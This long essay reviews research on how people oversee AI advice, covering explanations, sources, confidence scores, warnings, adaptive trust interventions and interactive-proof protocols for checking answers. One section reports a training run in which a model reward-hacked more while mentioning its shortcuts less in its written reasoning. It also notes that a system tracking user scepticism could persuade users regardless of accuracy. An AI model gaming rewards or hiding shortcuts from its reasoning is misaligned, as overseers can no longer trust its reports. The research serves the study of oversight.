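When an answer came with only an explanation, people rated the justification as highly for wrong answers as for right ones. The explanations therefore barely helped them tell the two apart, and people became more willing to accept both. Sources helped more: with them, people accepted more right answers and caught more wrong ones than they did with neither explanations nor sources. They also overrode wrong answers more often than right ones, which reversed the pattern seen without sources.

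The low catch rates partly reflect the questions, which the researchers chose because fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered them correctly. The links all led to real, relevant pages, whereas chatbots sometimes cite pages that do not exist or do not support their claims. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. Some said they had rejected answers simply because there were no links, so part of the benefit may have come from treating missing links as a warning sign.

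Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answered "yes" to a question about South America, but then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People overrode 30% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 17% of those with consistent ones. This difference fits the hope that flawed explanations help people notice wrong answers, but people still accepted about 70% of the answers with contradictory explanations. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

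### More acceptance, higher accuracy

An explanation that makes people accept more of an AI's answers, both right and wrong, can still raise their accuracy if the AI is usually right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows how in an experiment where 240 people with some experience of buying or assessing used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. The AI, a version of GPT-5.1, was right about 75% of the cars. Some participants saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical specifications. Half of each group also got written explanations.

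| What participants saw | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 61.8% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 63.1% | 66.9% |

Explanations raised accuracy by 2.1 points in the first case and 3.8 in the second. Across both cases, people with explanations accepted 74.6% of the AI's right verdicts, compared with 69.9% without them. They overrode 37.7% of its wrong verdicts, compared with 40.0% without explanations, a difference that could easily be chance. Because right verdicts were three times as common as wrong ones, accepting more verdicts raised accuracy overall. Explanations did not significantly improve people's ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones, and every group would have been more accurate if it had accepted every verdict.

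Seeing the separate verdicts made people worse at catching the AI's errors. They overrode 35.8% of its wrong verdicts, compared with 41.9% for people who saw only the overall verdict. People took agreement between the photographs and the specifications as a reason to accept the conclusion, but their decisions hardly changed when the two conflicted.

In this experiment, agreement between the two verdicts was not evidence that the AI was right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether its verdicts agreed or not. They did not tell the participants this, and treating agreement as a good sign would often be reasonable. But an overseer seldom knows how independent the two verdicts are, which is also a problem with second opinions from similar systems.

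*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) provides the best estimate of how much explanations help on average. This meta-analysis pooled 33 experiments in which people made decisions that were either right or wrong. People who had AI advice with explanations outperformed people working alone by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but outperformed people who had AI advice without explanations by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.09 means that an average person with explanations does better than about 54% of people who have only the advice.

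Even that small gain may be an overestimate. Haag graded each study's risk of bias, using signs such as unclear random assignment or the exclusion of participants after the experiment began. Explanations added 0.05 standard deviations in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average was 0.07 and no longer statistically significant. The comparison between people with advice and people working alone did not show this pattern, so the benefit of advice itself looks more secure.

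Haag found no significant difference between explanations that showed which features had influenced the AI, those that showed what would have changed its answer, and those that showed similar cases. The analysis did not cover the free-text reasoning that language models write. It also measured only accuracy, so a gain could come from catching errors or, as with the used cars, from accepting more advice.

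### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger benefit in an experiment with 101 radiologists in the United States, who had an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan, typing the diagnosis instead of choosing it from a list. One group worked without AI. Each of the other three saw GPT-4's output in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a differential diagnosis (five possibilities, most likely first, with a short justification for each), or step-by-step reasoning that ended in one diagnosis.

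| Format of GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Doctors' gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% for the first of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

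The ranges in the last two columns cover both cases with correct explanations and cases with incorrect ones. For the differential diagnosis, "followed" means the doctor gave the first diagnosis on the list.

Doctors who saw the reasoning did best, scoring 12.2 percentage points above those without AI and 7.2 above those who saw a single diagnosis. Doctors who saw a differential diagnosis were by far the most likely to follow GPT-4 when its first choice was wrong. In three of the seven cases where this happened, the right diagnosis was further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options can seem complete, which discourages doctors from considering anything else. Doctors use such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early, but here the lists seem to have had the opposite effect.

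Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped doctors identify and correct its errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with a differential diagnosis. Doctors followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, and 25 to 31% of those that came with little or no explanation. Doctors shown the reasoning therefore did better than those shown a single diagnosis because they followed right diagnoses more often, not because they rejected more wrong ones. The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered little. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, doctors followed it 94% of the time if the reasoning was flawed and 91% if it was correct.

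GPT-4 was also more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, getting 80% of the cases right compared with 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. A doctor who copied every answer would have gained five points from this difference alone, which is most of the 7.2-point advantage.

The researchers tried to remove this confound in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, doctors who saw the reasoning still did better than the other two groups with AI. But when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the reasoning had no significant advantage, with doctors right 94.0% of the time with the reasoning and 95.8% with the differential diagnosis. This restriction also removes the cases where the format was most likely to matter, as Spitzer and colleagues point out, so the result does not prove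 that the format had no effect.

GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so by the stricter standard of success, even the best format did not make the doctors' review worthwhile. Each group had only 23 to 30 doctors, and GPT-4 got only four cases wrong when it gave its reasoning. An experiment that showed the same diagnoses in every format, and included more wrong ones, would give a clearer answer.

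### Explanations that people can check

Most explanations make little difference. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this is because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the AI's answer. Whether it faithfully describes the AI's process is "largely irrelevant" for this purpose.

A maze shows how an explanation can help a person check an AI's answer. The AI says whether a route exists from the entrance to the exit, and the person decides whether to believe it. If the AI says only "yes", the person has to take its word or solve the maze. If it also highlights a route, they can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. They can do this without knowing how the AI found the route.

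The same asymmetry appears in problems that computer scientists call NP-complete, where finding a solution may take exponentially long but checking one is quick. A check can also be conclusive only when it succeeds. An unbroken route proves that the maze has a solution, but one that hits a wall doesn't prove that it has none, since another route might work.

Unlike the highlighted route, explanations for most other tasks don't let an overseer check the AI's answer. Suppose an AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend and reports that age and earlier arrests influenced the prediction most. A judge can agree that these factors matter and still have no way to tell whether the prediction is right. Highlighting the words that led an AI to classify a review as fake has the same weakness. In a study by Schemmer and colleagues, such highlights did not significantly help participants resist wrong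 advice.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. They judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of them, on tasks that included solving mazes, answering trivia questions and finding answers in Wikipedia. In all five, the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. The pair did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did so when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence.

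This pattern depends on Fok and Weld's own judgments about which explanations allowed verification, made when the experiments' results were already published. They acknowledge that verifiability is a matter of degree. It also depends on the person as well as the task. A cardiologist can check a claim about a heart tracing that a pharmacist can't. A stronger test would have independent judges rate how easily people could verify each explanation before anyone knew the results.

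Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), whose experiments used a maze task of this kind, add an account of when people bother to check. They propose that people weigh the effort of examining an explanation against what they stand to gain from it. In a simple version, where *e* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *L* is what a wrong answer would cost the reviewer and a check always reveals an error, checking is worthwhile if

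cost of checking < *e* × *L*

If a wrong answer creates an hour of extra work for the reviewer and the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a check saves 12 minutes on average, so a ten-minute check is worthwhile. If the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, a check saves three minutes on average, and a ten-minute check takes longer than it saves. An explanation that shortens the check to two minutes makes it worthwhile at either error rate, but even a well-written explanation doesn't change whether to check if the check still takes ten minutes.

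This account also implies that reviewers will check too little when a mistake would mostly harm someone else. A pharmacist who is behind on orders loses time with every check, while a wrong dose mostly harms the patient.

The account could explain why people sometimes fail to make even an easy check. The Greek teachers often missed a fair mark that they could have found by counting. Most participants in the experiment with Theta never opened a link. These results are consistent with Fok and Weld's view that an explanation has to be checkable to help, since they don't claim that people will always check it. But a hospital that adds links to its dosing system cannot assume that pharmacists will follow them.

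### Learning about oneself from an explanation

*Knowing (Not) to Know* gives further evidence that explanations can be useful for more than checking answers. It reports an experiment in which 149 German estate agents chose, for each apartment, whether to predict the price themselves or leave the prediction to an AI. Before they started, a randomly chosen group saw charts of how features such as location generally affected the AI's predictions, along with three examples. The agents could not see the AI's predictions for the apartments and got no feedback until the end, so they had no answers to check.

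The charts still helped. Agents who saw them overestimated their own accuracy by 29.3 percentage points on average, compared with 43.3 for agents who didn't. They also left more predictions to the AI, 54% compared with 41%. The average error across all predictions, whether the agent or the AI made them, was about €184,000 with the charts and €335,000 without.

The charts mainly changed the agents' confidence in their own judgment. They did not significantly change how accurate the agents thought the AI was, or how accurately the agents predicted prices. In a second experiment, 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether borrowers would repay loans, and the effect appeared mainly when the AI's logic differed from the participant's own. This suggests why the agents' confidence changed. An agent who discovers that the AI weighs location quite differently may start to question their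 own method.

An explanation that corrects overseers' overconfidence in their own judgment could therefore help those who judge an AI by comparing its answers with their own, even if it contains no information about the particular case. But lower confidence helps only overseers who were overconfident. It could increase overreliance among those who already doubt themselves too much, as some of the doctors listening to heart sounds seem to have done.

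The estate agents' average error was still well above the €114,000 the AI would have averaged alone. The result is therefore compatible with Fok and Weld's narrower claim, which concerns explanations that help a person who can see the AI's advice do better with it than either the person or the AI would alone. Choosing who should do a task also differs from reviewing an output, so the benefit might not carry over to the pharmacist.

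Fok and Weld also accept that a faithful account of the process may help with other tasks, such as debugging an AI or predicting how it will perform on new cases. A pharmacist who learned that the dosing system ignores dialysis would know to doubt its doses for dialysis patients before seeing any of those doses. An unfaithful account could lead the pharmacist to focus on the wrong patients.

### Shortcuts that disappear from the written reasoning

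Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer may take this text as a record of how the model reached its answer. A finding Google published in October 2026 shows how training can make this record less complete.

Developers train models by rewarding outputs that score well on some test. A model can sometimes earn the reward through a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

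During training, features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Anyone judging by the reasoning alone would have thought that the penalty was working. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

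If hacks increased by 26%, as the features associated with them did, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. The model would have mentioned about 80 of them, down from about 89, and left out about 46, up from about 11. An overseer who counted only the admitted hacks would have seen a modest improvement even though the total had grown.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Other developers may have different policies, and their models may be better or worse at keeping things out of their reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what appears in their reasoning.

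Google studied one small run, and its result does not show how often this happens in the products that pharmacists, caseworkers and other professionals use. Still, it shows why a missing admission is weaker evidence than an admission. Suppose a system takes a shortcut in 10% of its tasks and never admits to one it did not take. If its reasoning omits 11.2% of the shortcuts it takes, the chance that it took one when the reasoning mentions none is about 1.2%. If its reasoning omits 36.4%, the chance is about 3.9%.

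Google's researchers could find the unmentioned shortcuts because they had the solutions and the training record to compare with the text. An overseer who has only the text cannot tell which of those two figures applies, because that depends on how the developer trained the model. They can still check particular claims in the text. If the reasoning cites a blood test from Monday, the pharmacist can open the chart and see whether the result is there, even if the model chose the dose for some other reason.

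## Confidence scores, stated limits and warnings

Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each answer. The pharmacist might see a proposed vancomycin dose with "80%" beside it. The score doesn't explain the dose, but it could help the pharmacist decide which doses to recheck. Whether it can be used this way depends on two easily confused properties.

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that 80% of the answers marked 80% are right. A score ranks cases well if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. A common measure of ranking is the AUC, which *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores separate right answers from wrong ones no better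 than chance, and an AUC of 1 means they separate them perfectly.

Unlike these two properties of the system, calibrated trust is a property of the overseer, who can ignore a good score or trust a bad one too much.

The table compares three hypothetical dosing systems that each get 80 of 100 doses right. The last column assumes a pharmacist who is right 70% of the time on every kind of case and accepts the system's dose whenever its score is above 70%.

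| System | Scores it reports | Calibrated? | AUC | Accuracy with the pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all 100 doses (80 right) | Yes | 0.50 | 80% |
| B | 90% on 80 doses (72 right), 40% on 20 doses (8 right) | Yes | 0.75 | 86% |
| C | 99% on 80 doses (72 right), 85% on 20 doses (8 right) | No | 0.75 | 80% |

System A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the pharmacist decide which doses to override. With system B, the pharmacist replaces the 20 doubtful doses with their own and gets 14 right instead of 8. System C ranks the doses in the same order as B, but its scores are too high, so a pharmacist who trusts them accepts every dose.

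System C is easier to repair. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) points out that developers can often correct calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores, whereas better ranking usually requires changes to the model or its training. A pharmacist who sees outcomes could even rescale the scores informally. Ten doses marked 85% would usually be enough to show that the true figure is far lower, and system C would give that score to about ten doses in every 50.

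### When to accept the AI's answer

Li and Steyvers derive the best policy for someone who has their own answer and sees the AI's answer with a score. Accept the AI's answer if

P(AI is right, given its score) > P(overseer is right)

and otherwise keep your own. This is the rule the pharmacist in the table follows. It needs an honest score, or at least one the overseer knows how to translate, and an overseer who knows their own accuracy.

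System C shows the effect of an overconfident score, but an overconfident overseer does more damage. If the pharmacist using system B believes they are right 95% of the time, they will override every dose that differs from their own, and accuracy will fall to the pharmacist's 70%. A pharmacist who thinks they are right only 35% of the time will accept every dose and end up at 80%. Errors of this size are realistic, since the German estate agents who saw no charts of the AI's logic overestimated their own accuracy by 43 percentage points.

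A single figure for people's own accuracy can also mislead them. The tutors who judged praise did worse on the cases the AI got wrong, and pharmacists may likewise struggle with the doses that system B marks 40%. If they get half of those 20 doses right, total accuracy is 82%, but if they get only 40% right, they do no better than if they had accepted all of system B's answers.

The rule also becomes less useful as the AI becomes more accurate than the overseer. Li and Steyvers note that someone who is guessing should always defer to the AI. How well the AI's scores rank the cases then makes no difference. The same is true for a skilled pharmacist if even the system's lowest-scoring doses are right more often than the pharmacist's own. A low score could still be a reason to send the case to someone more accurate.

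Li and Steyvers tested whether people benefit from better ranking by assigning each of 110 people in the United States to one of five AIs. In each of 100 rounds, participants watched a three-second animation of coloured dots and said which of four colours was most common. They then saw the AI's answer and its confidence, could change their own answer, and learned the right one.

| AI accuracy | AUC of its scores | People's accuracy before advice | After advice |
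|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The first four AIs were equally accurate, so the rise from 67% to 78% came from people getting better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The fifth AI's accuracy was 11 points lower, but it still helped people more than the three AIs whose confidence scores ranked their answers less well. People used the scores well, but not perfectly. With an almost perfect ranking, someone could reach about 84% by accepting the AI's answer in the 66% of cases where it was right and relying on their own in the rest.

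The conditions were favourable because constant feedback let people learn what the scores meant and the AUC was 0.99, which few real systems reach. Accuracy and ranking also tend to go together, so a buyer will rarely face a clear choice between them. Their correlation was 0.84 across about 100 versions of language models on one reading test.

### The overseer's own confidence shifts

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that overseers' estimates of their own accuracy are not separate from the AI's score, although the rule treats them as if they were. They asked 270 people to predict from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants did 40 cases alone, 40 with an AI and 40 more alone, giving their confidence each time before they saw any advice. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was also 80%. Participants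 working alone were right 64% of the time.

During the second stage, people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's confidence level, but their accuracy did not change. Some of this shift remained after the AI was gone. The shift was similar whether people took advice from the AI or only watched it decide, so it may also affect overseers who monitor a system without reviewing each output.

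Someone who is right 64% of the time but becomes 80% sure will override the AI too often. Someone who started out 95% sure will be better calibrated after drifting down, but only by luck, because the AI's confidence contains no information about their skill. Telling people after each case whether they had been right reduced the drift, so overseers who don't get this feedback are the most exposed to it.

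### High and low confidence labels

In the dot experiment, the scores were at worst uninformative. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) studied confidence labels that were sometimes reversed. They gave 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People answered, saw a simulated AI's advice labelled high, medium or low confidence, and answered again. The AI was right on half the puzzles.

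On eight puzzles, the label showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one, and people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On seven, the label showed high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one, and accuracy rose by 2 points. The remaining five had the medium label.

The paper calls the two kinds of label calibrated and miscalibrated, but the distinction is closer to one of ranking. A single answer can't show whether a score is calibrated, because a system with calibrated scores is still wrong on a fifth of the answers it marks 80%. The experiment shows how strongly people follow a label, regardless of how reliable it is.

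The most harm occurred when the AI was right but its confidence label was low. By the paper's measure, the odds were then about 6 to 1 that people whose first answer was wrong would stay wrong rather than adopt the AI's right answer, compared with about 1 to 2 when the label was high. When the AI was wrong and people had started with the right answer, the odds that they would abandon it were about 1 to 2 with a high label and about 1 to 7 with a low one.

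High labels therefore made people accept more advice, and low labels less, whether the advice was right or wrong. This improves decisions only as far as the labels distinguish right advice from wrong, and these labels hardly did. They pointed the right way on 8 of the 15 puzzles that had a high or low label, and nobody told the participants this. In a pilot study, people working alone had solved only about 26% of the puzzles, so by Li and Steyvers' rule, participants should have accepted even low-confidence advice if it was right more than about a quarter of the time. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap between 20 points and 2.

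### What readers infer from the text

A chatbot usually shows no confidence score, so its users have to judge from the wording how sure to be of an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared these judgments with the models' internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. In their first experiment, 122 people read answers with ordinary explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

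The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for readers' estimates, which was only a little better than guessing. Most of the models' information about which answers were doubtful never reached the readers. On multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those that began "I am sure". They were also more confident in longer answers, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers that gave only the level of certainty.

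Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed the second experiment, keeping only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Readers' estimates of whether these responses were correct were better calibrated and better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. But the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because they could recognise a doubtful answer but had no better one to replace it with. They departed from the AI's answer in about 18% of cases, and in those cases they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answer was right 39% of the time.

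A professional with expertise in the subject might gain more from a warning, since a pharmacist who is warned about a dose can work out a different one. The models in these experiments are several generations old, so the size of the gap may have changed, and an overseer without inspection access cannot measure it.

### Warnings and stated limits

The simplest warning is a line telling users to verify the AI's answers. It is the same for every answer, so it contains no information about which ones to doubt, like system A's constant 80%. It can help users tell right answers from wrong ones only by prompting them to check for themselves.

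Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared such a disclaimer with highlighting the words the language model was least certain of and with giving guidance without stating the answer outright. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the law-school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes wrong.

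Most of the interventions made people rely less on the advice, whether it was good or bad. The exception was the disclaimer on the logic questions, which made people better at deciding when to rely on the advice, probably because readers can check a logical argument for flaws but can't recount beans in a photograph. This was only one of several comparisons and rested on two questions, so it needs repeating. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance. It marks uncertainty about a word, which may have little to do with whether the claim is true.

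As with cognitive forcing, a general drop in reliance can still be worthwhile when accepting a wrong output does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

A developer could instead describe the system's particular weaknesses. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 people in the United Kingdom who judged an AI's predictions about 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, participants saw the AI's melanoma score, a score for how closely the image resembled the AI's training data, and a map of the image areas that influenced the prediction. They rated how much they trusted the prediction and how accurate they thought it was.

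During the introduction, one group saw no example predictions. A second group saw examples where the AI was confident, a third saw examples where it was unconfident, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each, and was warned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a great deal. The groups saw this material only once, and no warning appeared on individual cases.

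Learning about the weakness affected only the ratings of individual predictions, and only in comparison with some groups. It had no reliable effect on a general questionnaire about trust in the system. People who knew about the weakness trusted the predictions more than people who had seen no examples (an average of about 73 versus 67 out of 100). Their ratings were closer to some measures of the AI's performance but not others. Their ratings did not differ significantly from those of the group that saw the same kinds of examples without the weakness, so the disclosure itself may have contributed little.

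Participants' calibration did not steadily improve over the 15 cases either. They never learned which lesions were cancerous and, as laypeople, had little basis for working it out, so they had few ways to discover when the AI was wrong. Doctors who see biopsy results might still learn when to trust it.

The heart-sound experiment suggests that a general statement about performance can also do harm when it stops being true. Participants had read that the failing AI was 96% accurate.

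### Adapting to the overseer's current trust

Warnings that never change may not help people who already doubt the system. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested help that depends on how much the user trusts the AI at that moment. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed written cases, 30 each. They answered, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence score, answered again, learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

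When doctors disagreed with the AI's diagnosis, their trust in it predicted whether they would accept the diagnosis anyway. If the AI was wrong, they switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. If the AI was right, they rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

The researchers then had the system explain why its answer might be right when trust was below 5, and why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. One version used a real language model, Llama 3.1, and had 30 laypeople in each group. The results below are from that version at those moments, and count only cases where the person and the AI had disagreed.

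| | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right answers, at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong answers, at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Sum of both error rates, at low or high trust | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Final accuracy, at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The most important result is the sum in the third row, which fell by about 15 points. This suggests that people got better at telling the AI's correct advice from its incorrect advice. If they had only become more accepting at low trust and more sceptical at high trust, each gain could have come with an equal loss, and the sum would not have fallen. The experiments with the simulated AI had similar results, for doctors as well as laypeople. Showing the same explanations all the time worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. Making people wait ten seconds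 before deciding helped when trust was high, but showing an "AI is thinking" message when trust was low did not help.

These comparisons are weaker than ordinary randomised ones. The researchers assigned people to groups at random but compared them only at moments when trust was low or high, and the intervention itself could change who reached those moments and on which questions. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust is not always a mistake, because the AI may be much better than the user.

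A hospital would have trouble copying the method because it relied on people rating their trust after every case and on immediate feedback about outcomes. Attempts to infer trust from the course of the session did poorly, and the estimates correlated at most 0.51 with people's own ratings. The method also raises an ethical problem, since a system that detects when users are sceptical could be used to persuade them whether or not its advice is right. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the system is modelling their trust.

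### Letting the AI answer unreviewed

Almost all this evidence concerns people reviewing an answer they can see. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, also studied the decision to let an AI act without review, which is closer to supervising an agent. They ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams and chose AI teammates from 16 agents. In one type of question, an agent could buzz in and answer by itself, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game.

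Eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have by leaving their agents active throughout, according to the researchers' estimates. Teams relied mainly on how accurate an agent had recently been. But 73% of the muting decisions came later than they would have with perfect foresight, often after the agent had already lost points. Muting an agent late in a game loses a few points, but in other settings, an overseer who has to see several failures before stopping an agent may let serious harm occur.

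On the other type of question, teams gave their own answer, saw answers from two agents with confidence scores and explanations, and then settled on a final answer. Their first answers were right 43% of the time, an agent picked at random was right 59% of the time, and the teams' final answers were right 82% of the time. Choosing the right agent on every question with hindsight would have given 78%. These teams therefore met the stricter standard of success, which most human-AI pairs fail. They were experts, saw results as they played, and faced questions written so that people and AI would find different ones hard.

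Teams cited confidence scores for only about 2% of their revisions, and going by the scores led to the right answer 52% of the time. One reason the scores helped so little is that different systems' scores are not on the same scale. When asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%.

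When agents disagreed, the share of cases in which teams picked the right one rose from 27% to 75% during the tournament. Teams had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because accepting more or fewer answers overall would not help them choose between two. But the question themes changed from round to round, so practice may not explain all of the improvement.

Explanations that pointed to specific clues in the question seemed to help. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when they had such explanations. Grounding in evidence was the only feature the researchers examined that was among the best predictors of both whether an agent was right and whether people chose its answer. One team had the same answer as an agent that was 95% confident, but switched to the answer of an agent that was 80% confident because the second agent's explanation cited the text of the question.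 The second answer was right. The study was observational, so agents that cited evidence may also have been better in other ways.

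## Accepting an answer by checking parts of it

The trivia teams often could not have produced the right answer themselves, but they could check whether the clue an agent cited fitted. In Fok and Weld's maze example, following one highlighted route shows whether the answer is right. For most answers, no single check can show whether the whole is right, so the overseer has to make several and work out how much they prove together.

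### Interactive proofs

In the 1980s, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff formalised the interactive proof, in which a verifier with little computing power checks a claim made by a prover with unlimited computing power. The verifier questions the prover, choosing some of the questions at random.

In a standard illustration, a colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to them, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A friend who sees two colours can always tell, but if the balls are the same colour, the friend can only guess, and has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing right ten times in a row. After ten right answers, the colour-blind person has good grounds to believe the claim,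 even though they still can't see the difference and have learned nothing about how the friend's eyes work.

An interactive proof needs to be sound, meaning that false claims rarely pass, and complete, meaning that true claims usually pass if the prover is honest. Soundness resembles a high catch rate, but it is a stronger requirement because it has to hold whatever the prover says, not just for the errors a system usually makes. Completeness resembles a low false-override rate. Either property is of little use without the other, and the same is true of the two rates.

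### A protocol for reviewers who make mistakes

The classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that performs every check correctly. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) adapted it to a person reviewing a language model's answer. The review starts with a fixed claim, such as "this conference schedule has no conflicts", and the AI's initial case for it. In each round, the person chooses a check, the AI supplies the details needed, and the person carries out the check. If a check fails, the person rejects the claim. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold they set in advance. If they run out of rounds first, they reject it.

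The person may also ask the AI to clarify something, but even a convincing answer adds no evidence. In consultancy, by contrast, a persuasive argument alone can convince the judge.

The evidence is a number, *M*, that starts at 1. Let *b* be an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and *s* a lower limit on the chance that the person performs the check correctly. In the worst case, a botched check always passes, so a false claim passes each round with a probability of at most

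1 − *s*(1 − *b*)

Each pass divides *M* by this number, which makes *M* larger. The person accepts when *M* reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest chance of accepting a false claim that they are willing to tolerate. Zhang and colleagues prove that

P(accept | the claim is false) ≤ δ

The proof treats *M* like the money of a gambler who never gets a favourable bet. When the claim is false, a failed check wipes out the money, and a passed check multiplies it by too little for it to grow on average. A gambler who starts with £1 under these conditions has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. The limit therefore holds however the AI adapts its answers, and the person needn't decide in advance how many checks to make.

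For true claims, let *u* be the lowest chance that an honest AI supplies what a check needs. If *u* and *s* stay the same throughout and the threshold takes *k* passes, then

P(accept | the claim is true) ≥ (*us*)ᵏ

because, in the worst case, one inadequate answer or one botched check is enough to get a true claim rejected.

Anyone who applies the protocol has to justify the three limits. They can get *b* from the structure of the task. If a schedule must meet *J* requirements and violates at least one, checking one at random finds a violation with probability at least 1/*J*. This works only if the list is complete, the person draws it up before talking to the AI, and they check the schedule against records that the AI can't alter.

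The limit on human mistakes is harder to establish because it has to hold in every round, even when the person is tired or the AI presents accurate records in a confusing way. Zhang and colleagues point out that an average success rate across people or tasks is not evidence for such a limit.

### Checking a rota

Suppose an AI draws up a hospital pharmacy's weekly rota, which must meet 20 requirements, such as enough rest between shifts and a senior pharmacist on duty every night. The manager who reviews it would struggle to produce a good rota but can easily check any one requirement against the staff records.

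This week's rota violates four of the 20 requirements. If the manager draws requirements at random, and may draw the same one twice, each check has an 80% chance of finding no violation. The chance that *k* checks all find none is 0.8ᵏ, which first falls below 5% at 14 checks.

Now suppose the manager gets each check right 98% of the time, and every mistake makes a satisfied requirement look violated. A faultless rota then passes all 14 checks with probability 0.98¹⁴, or about 75%, so the manager rejects about a quarter of the faultless rotas.

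The manager also doesn't know how many requirements a bad rota violates. If it violates only one, k random checks will all miss it with probability 0.95ᵏ, so the manager needs 59 checks to bring that probability below 5%.

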